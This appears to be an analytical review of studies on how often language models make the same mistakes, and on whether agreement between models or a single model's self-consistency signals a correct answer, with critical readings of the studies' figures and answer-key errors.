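1. Find the observed agreement. A language model gives each option a probability. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for option A, do the same for every other option, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the chance that the models would match if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities.
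2. Find the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, this is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1).
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and divide by 1 minus the second figure.

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. In the previous section's two pairs, all four models were right on 80% of four-option questions, so the expected agreement for each pair is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If each model puts all its probability on the answer it gives, the independent pair agrees on 65.3% of questions and scores 0, while the overlapping pair agrees on 79.2% and scores (0.792 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.40.

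Probabilities contain information that the final answers lose. One model might split its probability 51% to 49% between two options and another 49% to 51%, so they give opposite answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical. A drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA can rise when models become more confident, even if they make exactly the same mistakes as before. For example, two identical models that spread their probability evenly over all the options score 0, because answers drawn at random from those probabilities would match only at the chance rate.

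### Mistakes grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, both on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The rise appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. It also appeared when they used only each model's top answer, so growing confidence doesn't explain it. Another measure, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend.

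Goel and colleagues then checked three possible explanations for the trend. One, that strong models look alike because they have solved the easy questions and only the hard ones remain, seems to explain little of it. When the researchers grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly, average similarity hardly changed from group to group, rising only slightly on the hardest questions.

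The second check compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have also trained on examples of how to follow requests. Similarity rose faster as accuracy increased among the tuned models. Goel and colleagues say the likely reason is that developers used similar example sets, but they didn't test this.

The third check compared transformers, the design behind most language models, with Mamba, an alternative design. The tuned Falcon Mamba model had a CAPA of 0.11 with the Falcon transformer from the same developer. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. But the Falcon transformer scored 0.17 with a Llama model and 0.16 with one from Mistral, while Falcon Mamba scored only 0.07 and 0.06 with the same two. These results cover only a few models, but a panel that includes a different architecture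 might share fewer mistakes than their conclusion suggests.

### Some shared mistakes are mistakes in the key

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that all of them missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. The models are now old, but the result affects how to read later measurements. The models didn't usually all choose the same wrong answer. Across these questions, the share choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, which is what random choice would produce, to 100%.

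On one question, all 37 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. On six other questions, 36 of the models did the same. In six of these seven cases, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

A few errors in a test's answer key can distort the same-error rate. Suppose two models make independent errors and would each score 80% on a four-option test with a perfect key. Their same-error rate would be 33%. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, the measured rate rises to 50%, because the models usually agree on the true answer to those questions and their matching answers are counted as shared mistakes. For two models that would score 95%, the measured rate would be 89%. They rarely both make a real mistake, so most of their joint errors come from questions where the key is wrong.

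Faulty keys therefore produce the same pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report, with shared errors increasing with accuracy, but these keys can't explain most of the overlap among the older models. In Bradley's data, the median pair was wrong together on about 4,600 questions. Even if 5% of the keys were faulty, that would be about 600 questions, or 13% of the pair's joint errors. The newest models make far fewer errors, so their same-error rate might mostly measure the quality of the test if no one has checked the keys.

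The studies also support one another less than fully independent studies would. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face questions are the same MMLU-Pro questions that Goel and colleagues and Bradley used, so the same faulty questions affect all three studies. HELM and Big-Bench Hard provide some separate evidence.

### Shared failures among 2026 models

Recent studies of the strongest models mostly measure how often models are wrong together, rather than how often they give the same wrong answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company Kaikaku, Chen (2026) counted the questions that every model got wrong in a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This count is an upper limit on how often all the models made the same mistake, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers.

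| Task | Every model wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Programming contest problems | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The last two rows come from the same science test, GPQA-Diamond. When Chen removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and there were now questions that no model answered correctly. Lucky guesses explain much of the difference. A model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if 20 models guessed, they would all miss a question only 0.3% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide a gap in knowledge that every model shares. The free-response figure is more relevant to doctors and lawyers, who seldom get to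 choose from a list that includes the right answer. However, that figure rests on only ten questions, and some of those may be marking errors, since five AI judges did the marking.

Chen also confirmed the earlier warning about using results from pairs of models to judge a large panel. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 AI models would fail on the same 2.1% of MATH-500 questions. The actual share was two and a half times as high.

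Using models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on a mix of easier tests. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges that pick the better of two replies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges in Google's Gemini family. By the formula in the previous section, the six judges count as 1.9 independent votes.

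Pairing a frontier judge with a weaker, openly available one gave a correlation of just 0.07, which suggests that their opinions were nearly independent. But a weaker judge is also wrong more often, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that more independence did not always make the majority vote more accurate. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among frontier judges, and the experiment does not identify what causes that correlation.

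On specialist material, all the models in a small panel can give the same wrong answer to a substantial share of questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems has each of ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions, or 5.7%.

### Overlapping training text

Companies rarely disclose everything they trained a model on, so outsiders can't compare two commercial models that differ only in their training data. Evidence about why commercial models make the same mistakes is almost all correlational. Causal evidence comes from small models that researchers train themselves, changing one factor at a time.

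Shared training text is an obvious possible cause. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note that the GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. To test whether shared data makes models more alike, they trained pairs of small models on data sets that shared anywhere from none to all of their items, keeping the architecture and the amount of data constant. As the overlap increased, the models' internal representations (the numbers a model computes from its input) became more similar. This held for small language models and image classifiers and, with a few exceptions, for a third type of model.

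The researchers also varied the task while keeping the data the same. For example, two image models might train on identical pictures, with one learning to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the tasks overlapped, the more alike the models became. Overlap in both data and task had the strongest association with similarity. Commercial chatbots overlap in both, because they train on much of the same web data and do much the same job.

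This is causal evidence about representations, not errors. Li and colleagues also compared only small models with the same architecture, and they warn against applying the results to commercial systems. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained different kinds of prediction program on the same data and found that their errors were positively correlated in every pair. Because it did not compare them with programs trained on separate data, it can't show how much of the correlation came from using the same data.

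Different training text can produce different abilities. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small language models on either encyclopaedia articles from Britannica or BabyLM, a collection made for research on small models. The Britannica models were better at keeping track of objects in a story, and the BabyLM models were better at grammar. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, the grammar advantage appeared in every comparison and the tracking advantage in three out of four.

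Models can resemble each other even when they share no training documents. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of images from the same source were still very similar. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) followed language models through training and compared their predictions with simple word statistics, such as how often one word follows another. It found that models with different designs and training data went through the same phases. Two companies that trained models on separate copies of the medical literature would still both have its errors in their training data.

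### Errors that are common in the text

A mistake that many documents repeat should be harder for a model to avoid than one that varies from document to document. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training tiny models on mathematics problems with a known mix of correct and incorrect solutions. In one version, the incorrect solutions all followed the same false rules. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when incorrect solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of comparisons when they made up 80%.

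Random errors in the training data reduced accuracy less than consistent ones. A model with 12 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 47% of problems after training on random errors, but only 32% after training on consistent ones. This is probably because a model can learn a false rule as easily as a true one, but random errors follow no rule it could learn.

The experiment tests cause and effect, and it suggests why models tend to choose the same wrong answer. If hundreds of websites repeat an outdated drug dose, every model trained on them could learn that dose. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and learn from far messier text, so the experiment's percentages don't apply to them. But the same mechanism probably operates in them, because it doesn't depend on the subject being mathematics.

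### Training on another model's output

Developers often train a new model partly on text or labels produced by an existing one. The new model could then pick up the old one's mistakes even if the two companies' other data did not overlap. Partly for this reason, Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer when they measured the trend against model accuracy. They could not rule out copying between developers, which outsiders usually can't see. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 might have arisen this way, or one model might be a version of the other under a different name.

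Another experiment by Goel and colleagues, run for a different purpose, gives some causal evidence that training on another model's labels leads a model to repeat its mistakes. Using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, they trained the larger model in each pair on labels from the smaller, less capable one and, separately, on correct labels. The small model got some test questions wrong that the larger model got right after training on correct labels. After training on the small model's labels instead, the larger model got 28% of those questions wrong. Because the tasks had two possible answers, each of these errors was the same as the small model's.

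Copying doesn't account for all of the 28%, because training on a different random sample of data alone changed about 11% of a model's answers, and the questions in this group may be less stable than most. On questions whose labels it had trained on, the larger model repeated the small model's mistakes 44% of the time. A student model thus picks up some of its teacher's errors, but far from all of them.

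### Similar tuning

After the main training, developers tune a model to behave as an assistant, using example replies and often preference tuning, which rewards replies that people or other models rate highly. If companies reward the same qualities, their models could start giving the same answers. The steeper trend among instruction-tuned models fits this idea. So does the rise in CAPA between the Falcon transformer and a similar Llama model, from 0.04 in the base versions to 0.17 after tuning. But tuning can also make models more confident, which raises CAPA by itself. The evidence is also only correlational, because no one varied the tuning data while holding everything else constant.

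Models also resemble each other on tasks that have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 replies to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from the same model.

That finding is still in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study judged similarity against replies to unrelated requests. For example, any two metaphors about time will look alike beside a recipe. With a stricter comparison, much but not all of the effect disappeared, and changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied.

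*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 21 models on a word-generation exercise that psychologists use with people. For an average pair of models, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, compared with 90% for pairs of Anthropic models. Mixing models from different companies therefore added little variety. These results don't measure errors, and two models can write similar text without sharing a mistaken belief about a drug. They do suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models draw their ideas from different sources.

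### Shared search results and leaked questions

Chatbots that search the web can make the same mistake because they retrieve the same page. If three models all find a withdrawn dosing guideline and report it accurately, their agreement doesn't show that the dose is right. The leaderboard models answered without searching, so search can't explain the overlap measured there, but it could add to the overlap in everyday use. A researcher could measure this effect by testing the same models with and without a common set of documents.

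Test questions can also leak into the training text. This usually reduces shared errors, because models that have memorised the correct answers will agree on them. Agreement then looks more trustworthy on a public test than it would be on new questions. Leaks create shared errors only when the leaked answer is wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose outcomes the models might already have known, so such leaks were not the cause. Part of the correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But people face the same surprises, and the study cites typical correlations of only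 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### Questions that mislead

Some overlap may come from the questions alone. The chance levels of 13% and 33% assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but test writers try to include wrong options that look right. Suppose a question has nine wrong options and a good model can rule out seven of them. When two such models are both wrong, they will match half the time, even if they learned from entirely different text. Weaker models, which can rule out fewer options, will match less often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their measure, that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that more accurate models may prefer them. This preference could explain part of why more accurate models share more errors.

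An experiment by Bradley shows that the wording of the options can strongly influence which one a model chooses. He took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they referred to, and put each to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Even when he removed the question and left only the options, it still chose some far more often than others. It had no passage or question to work from in that case, so some of its consistency came from how the options were worded.

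Shared errors can also come from the position of the answer options. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions depended on the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content. Most of it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so the finding is a reason to shuffle the options in a test but doesn't explain shared errors in general.

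A better chance level would account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates a chance level from the other models in the comparison. It measures how often two of those models' wrong answers to the same question match, and counts a pair as unusually alike only if its wrong answers match more often than that. This separates what the two models share with each other from what all the models share, but it can't show whether the errors shared by all the models come from the question or from common training.

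Models also make similar errors on open-ended numerical questions, which have no tempting wrong options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Single estimates from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. The study lists three possible causes: knowledge learned from similar text, properties of the questions, and errors in the answer key. All three would produce the same correlations, but new training data would help only with the first, a reworded question with the second, and a corrected key with the third.

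## How well does agreement predict correctness on general tests?

The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. Ding asked GPT-4.1 the same graduate-level science questions many times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Liu gave competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test to four different models, and when all four gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time. Ding measured agreement among one model's repeated answers, while Liu measured agreement between models. The studies also differ in subject, answer format and the models used, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Both report oddly low scores for some of their models, which makes some of their figures hard to trust.

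### One model repeating itself

Ding's data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model) on two tests. The tests were GPQA Diamond, which has science questions with four options each, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Participants asked each of their questions 50 times, which produced 265,000 answers.

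The rank correlation between self-consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was positive for every combination of model, prompt and test, so more consistent answers were more likely to be right. But it was too weak for any cutoff to reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

Full GPT-4.1 got 52% of all its majority answers on GPQA wrong, so its 48% error rate at high self-consistency was only four points lower. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on the same questions was 48% overall and 36% when at least 80% of its answers matched. The full model reached that threshold more often (77% of the time, compared with 62% for mini), although it was no more accurate. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. Both models scored 48%, and the full model was again more consistent.

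Many of these errors recurred no matter who asked the question. On 28% of GPQA questions, full GPT-4.1 was wrong for every participant who asked it, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Asking again or rephrasing the prompt would probably not have exposed those mistakes.

Telling mini to reason step by step helped more. Its overall accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, and the error rate of its highly consistent answers fell from 39% to 28%. Ding found the accuracy gain convincing but the improvement in the correlation borderline.

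Self-consistency was more useful for reducing the amount of sampling. Stopping once the answers converged took about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. But sending mini's or nano's inconsistent answers to a larger model worked badly. The best such arrangement scored 36%, below the 40% that mini scored alone, because the full model was no better at the hard questions. Identifying a doubtful answer therefore helps only if someone or something more reliable can check it.

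### Shuffling the options

Ding tested how much of this consistency came from a preference for certain positions by putting the options of 48 GPQA questions into two new random orders and sampling each version 50 times. If a model can work out the answer, it should choose the same option even when that option's letter changes. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and full GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was there.

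Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for the full model. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain this, because the right answer was equally often A, B, C and D before the shuffle, so the preference should have lowered accuracy about as much in the original order. With 48 questions, the fall could be partly chance. The models may also have memorised some answer letters, or there may have been an error in relabelling the answer key. The change in content is better evidence of a position effect than the fall in accuracy.

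### Do GPT and Claude share their confident mistakes?

Ding also asked three Claude models the same questions ten times each and compared their majority answers with GPT-4.1's on 46 questions. The chance level in this table accounts for each model's tendency to choose certain answer letters.

| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
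| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Chance could not plausibly explain the overlap with Haiku and Sonnet, but it might explain the overlap with Opus. If the answer keys were wrong for three of the six matches with Opus, the rate would fall from 50% to 33%, close to chance. The three rows also share GPT-4.1's answers and many questions, so they aren't independent confirmations. Ding calls the check exploratory, and it mainly supports the findings of the much larger leaderboard studies.

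### Choosing an answer with several models

Liu compared self-consistency with cross-model agreement on seven tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method had to pick one. Self-consistency picked the most common answer among the 12. For cross-model agreement, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solved the problem without seeing Qwen's solutions, and the method picked the Qwen solution whose answer most of these three models also reached. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 solutions was right, which is the highest score either method could get.

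| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Cross-model agreement | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
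| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Cross-model agreement did better on every test, although the difference on GPQA could be due to chance. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six questions, and scores on such a short test vary a lot between runs of the same model. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one model on AIME 2024 scored between 60% and 80%. The seven-point gain on OlympiadBench is based on far more questions.

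Some of the gain may have come from the other models being better at mathematics. In Liu's tests on AIME 2024, self-consistency alone scored 63% when DeepSeek wrote the 12 solutions and 37% when Qwen wrote them. Letting DeepSeek choose among Qwen's solutions would probably improve the score whether or not different models make different mistakes.

A fairer comparison holds accuracy constant. Liu sampled each of the four models repeatedly, averaged the results, and compared them with panels that mixed the same four models. Mixing raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but changed it by between −0.8 and +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Diversity itself therefore made a large difference only on AIME 2024, a 30-question test on which Qwen was especially weak. Liu also acknowledges that when panel members differ greatly in strength, a vote doesn't beat the best member.

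The error correlations are consistent with this interpretation, averaging 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between different Qwen models and 0.47 between models from different companies. Most of the drop came from using different models, rather than from using models from different companies. On three of the five tests in this comparison, including GPQA, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of the models from different companies.

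Liu also measured how often a question that a panel got right had a higher level of agreement than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On AIME 2024, self-consistency, which samples one model repeatedly, scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than mixed panels. Liu concludes that a mixed panel is better for choosing an answer, while self-consistency is better for deciding which answers to trust. If that held generally, it would weaken the case for products that offer agreement between companies' models as a reason for confidence. But 30 questions are too few to establish it, and a panel of two to four votes has only a few possible levels of agreement.

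### When all four models agree

Liu also let the four models answer directly, without choosing among Qwen's solutions, which gives the panel's shared-error floor on each test.

| Test | Majority answer right | All four agree | Unanimous answer right | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
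| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero in competition mathematics and higher in science. That fits AIME and MATH-500, but OlympiadBench has a higher floor than GPQA. The perfect AIME record also comes from only 16 unanimous answers. A panel whose unanimous answers were wrong 17% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right.

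The error rate among agreed answers can be high even when the floor is low. The GPQA floor is only 3% because the panel rarely agreed. It was unanimous on 26 questions and wrong on six of them, or 23%. On MMLU-Pro, 30% of unanimous answers were wrong. A user who has just seen four models agree needs the error rate among unanimous answers, which the floor alone doesn't provide.

Agreement also predicted correctness in computer code. Liu ran four models' programs on the same inputs and counted them as agreeing if they produced the same outputs. All four agreed on 147 of 164 problems, and about 95% of the programs for those problems passed a separate set of tests, compared with about 53% for the 17 problems where they disagreed.

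### Scores far below the published ones

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developer's own report, gives that model 82.4% on GPQA Diamond, 85.0% on MMLU-Pro and 93.1% on AIME 2025 with its reasoning mode on. Liu's panel, which included DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 37%, 46% and 43% by majority vote. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since one model's GPQA score ranged only from 62% to 76% across the repeated runs in *Evaluation is All You Need*. Running the models without their reasoning modes might explain much of the shortfall on AIME, but is a less likely explanation for MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

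On GPQA, the models probably answered without seeing the options. Liu says the scoring matched option letters, but the mistakes quoted from GPQA are written-out answers, such as a pair of pH values. Written answers are harder to get right, and a program that compares wording can reject a correct one. Results from a second panel, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, also suggest a scoring problem. At least one of Qwen's 12 solutions was right for 53% of the GPQA questions, but this panel picked a right one for only 35.9%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists Kimi-K2-Thinking at 84.5% on the same test, so a panel this strong should have recognised more of the right answers.

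On six GPQA questions, all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Liu found that two of these were scoring mistakes and the models were right, which lowers the floor from 3% to 2%. On a third, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had the same quantity in kilojoules per gram. On a fourth, they named the right chemical product but left out details of its three-dimensional structure. On a fifth, they named a spectral line of hydrogen, which is closely related to the expected answer, the cold atomic gas between the stars. The sixth, about a particle accelerator, was the only one where they agreed on a clearly different number (2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536). The models might have answered three of these questions correctly if they had seen the options. These six cases are weak evidence that the models share false beliefs about science,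 though a wrong unit would still be a serious mistake in a drug dose.

The MMLU-Pro floor looks even less reliable. If DeepSeek had scored its published 85%, it would have been wrong on 15% of the questions. A floor of 14.3% would then mean that the other three models gave the same wrong answer as DeepSeek on almost all of those questions. Either the models performed far below their usual level, or the scoring rejected many right answers. In both cases, 14% is a poor estimate of how often these models normally agree on a wrong answer.

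The comparison between the two ways of choosing an answer is safer, because both were tested on the same questions and scored the same way. But scoring by wording could still put a mixed panel at a disadvantage, because different models are more likely to word the same answer differently than a single model is across its own responses. Liu's GPQA result may therefore understate the benefit of cross-model agreement.

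Ding's scores are also lower than those published elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 66.3% for the full model, 65.0% for mini and 50.3% for nano. An independent evaluation, *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, found almost the same scores (67%, 66% and 49%). Ding's figures are 48%, about 52% and 40%. The AIME scores are harder to compare because Ding used problems from many years and OpenAI reported only 2024.

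Part of the gap arose because the prompts asked for an answer without reasoning, since mini rose to 58% when told to reason. That doesn't explain the Claude results, because those models reason internally even when told to answer directly. Opus 4.7 scored 58% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 63%, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 83.4%. Some of that shortfall may come from the questions that Ding suspects are ambiguous or mislabelled.

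The 48% error rate therefore shouldn't be applied to GPT-4.1 in general. If the model's overall accuracy were its published 66%, and high self-consistency were as weak a sign of correctness as in Ding's data, about 30% of its highly consistent answers would be wrong, compared with 34% of all its answers. Scoring errors would also make self-consistency look like a weaker sign of correctness than it is. The finding that the full model was more consistent than mini without being more accurate is more reliable, because both models answered the same questions and were scored the same way.

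### Is it the subject or the answer format?

The floor for shared errors varies widely even among mathematics tests. GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench all ask for a worked-out answer instead of a letter, yet their floors range from 0.4% to 4.0%. Knowing that a question is mathematical therefore helps little in predicting how likely a shared error is. Difficulty doesn't explain the order either, because GSM8K is the easiest of the three but has a higher floor than MATH-500.

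More answer options should make it rarer for wrong answers to match by chance, yet Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, which Liu says forces wrong answers to match. If four models are all wrong and each picks a wrong option at random, they will all match about once in 700 questions when there are nine wrong options, and once in 27 when there are three. Wrong answers can match as often as they do on MMLU-Pro only if most errors fall on one or two options or the answer key is faulty, and either can happen with any number of options.

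Answer options can also lower the shared-error floor, because one model may guess correctly on a question that all the models would otherwise get wrong, as Chen's GPQA comparison suggested. But models that write their own answers can give many different wrong answers. Removing the options could therefore raise or lower the floor, depending on which effect is larger.

Ding's correlations were higher on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons. The answer format is a plausible reason, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and GPQA is multiple choice. A model that is guessing will rarely repeat the same number, but it can easily repeat a letter it tends to choose, as the shuffling experiment showed. The tests also differ in subject, so the comparison can't show whether format or subject caused the difference.

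These results show that format affects agreement, but they don't show a separate effect of subject. To test for one, a researcher could give the same panel the same questions with and without answer options, in several subjects, and have experts check the written answers. An easier first step would be to compare the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which all use the same format.

### What higher scores leave open

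Newer models score higher than those in both studies. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves about eight errors in 198 questions. If three models with that score miss different questions, an answer that all three share is almost certainly right. If they miss the same eight and choose the same wrong options, a shared answer is right 96% of the time, no more often than any one model's answer.

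In Liu's data, the panel's majority answer was right on 97.3% of GSM8K and 95.6% of MATH-500, so the two tests look about equally easy. But all four models agreed on about half of the majority's wrong answers on GSM8K, and on fewer than one in ten on MATH-500. Disagreement would therefore have flagged only about half of the errors on GSM8K but most of those on MATH-500. A user who knew only the two accuracies could not have predicted this difference, though faulty answer keys may account for some of the unanimous errors on GSM8K.

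Eight errors are also too few to measure how often models share a wrong answer, especially if two or three of them come from faulty answer keys.

### Voting on questions with no easy check

A person or program can verify answers in mathematics and code. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting where no such check is available, and concluded that it brings no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer. They put yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, common sense, future events and expert knowledge to five openly available models, 25 times each at two settings of randomness.

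Taking the majority of one model's 25 answers changed accuracy by between -3.9 and +5.9 percentage points on three of the four question sets, compared with the model's average single answer. Each set had 100 questions or fewer, so these results can't rule out a small benefit. They also can't show much about voting on the questions about future events, because the models were right about half the time on those and had little knowledge for a vote to draw on.

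The result for the common-sense questions is probably an error. Voting appeared to lower accuracy by 23 to 24 points for three of the four models tested. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, fell from 65% to 41%. A drop that large is possible only if the vote was close on many of the questions it got wrong. Close votes should often flip when the sampling is repeated, but changing the randomness setting changed the majority answer in only 1.5% of cases. The cause may be how the study handled unreadable answers and ties.

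The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from questions that leading models had answered wrongly. The five models' majority answers were right only 9% to 29% of the time, so choosing the opposite answer would have worked better. There were just 35 questions, and selecting them this way was bound to lower the models' scores. Still, the result shows that a majority vote can be wrong far more often than right on questions chosen for being misleading.

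Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. The predictions closely followed the actual votes, but the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. They conclude that models predict one another better than they identify the truth. A model could predict the vote well without understanding other models, by assuming that they share its opinion. Its prediction would be accurate whenever they did, even if they were all wrong.

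Voting is likely to fail on popular misconceptions. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) looked at questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, that offered both a plausible falsehood and a non-committal answer such as "I don't know". A majority vote chose the falsehood on 36.4% of these questions, slightly more than the best single model's 33.7%, so voting gave no protection against these falsehoods.

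### How the results fit together

To make the two main studies easier to compare, the last column shows how much agreement improves the odds that an answer is right. It gives the odds for an agreed answer divided by the odds for any majority answer on the same test. A value of 1 would mean that agreement doesn't improve the odds.

| Type of agreement | Test | All majority answers right | Agreed answers right | Odds multiplied by |
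|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, at least 80% self-consistency | GPQA | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, at least 80% | GPQA | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, at least 80% | GPQA | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Four models unanimous | GPQA | 37% | 77% | 5.7 |
| Four models unanimous | OlympiadBench | 73% | 93% | 4.5 |
| Four models unanimous | MATH-500 | 96% | 99.5% | 9 |
| Four models unanimous | GSM8K | 97% | 98.5% | 1.8 |
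| Four models unanimous | MMLU-Pro | 46% | 70% | 2.8 |

On GPQA, cross-model agreement looks like much stronger evidence than self-consistency. Part of its advantage comes from a stricter threshold, since the four models were unanimous on only 13% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 passed the 80% mark on 77%. Accepting agreement between three of the four models raises Liu's coverage to 31% and lowers the multiplier to 3.9. The two studies also used different models and probably different answer formats on GPQA. Liu's direct comparison on AIME 2024 favoured self-consistency for ranking answers. The evidence therefore supports using a mixed panel to choose an answer more than using one to decide whether to trust it.

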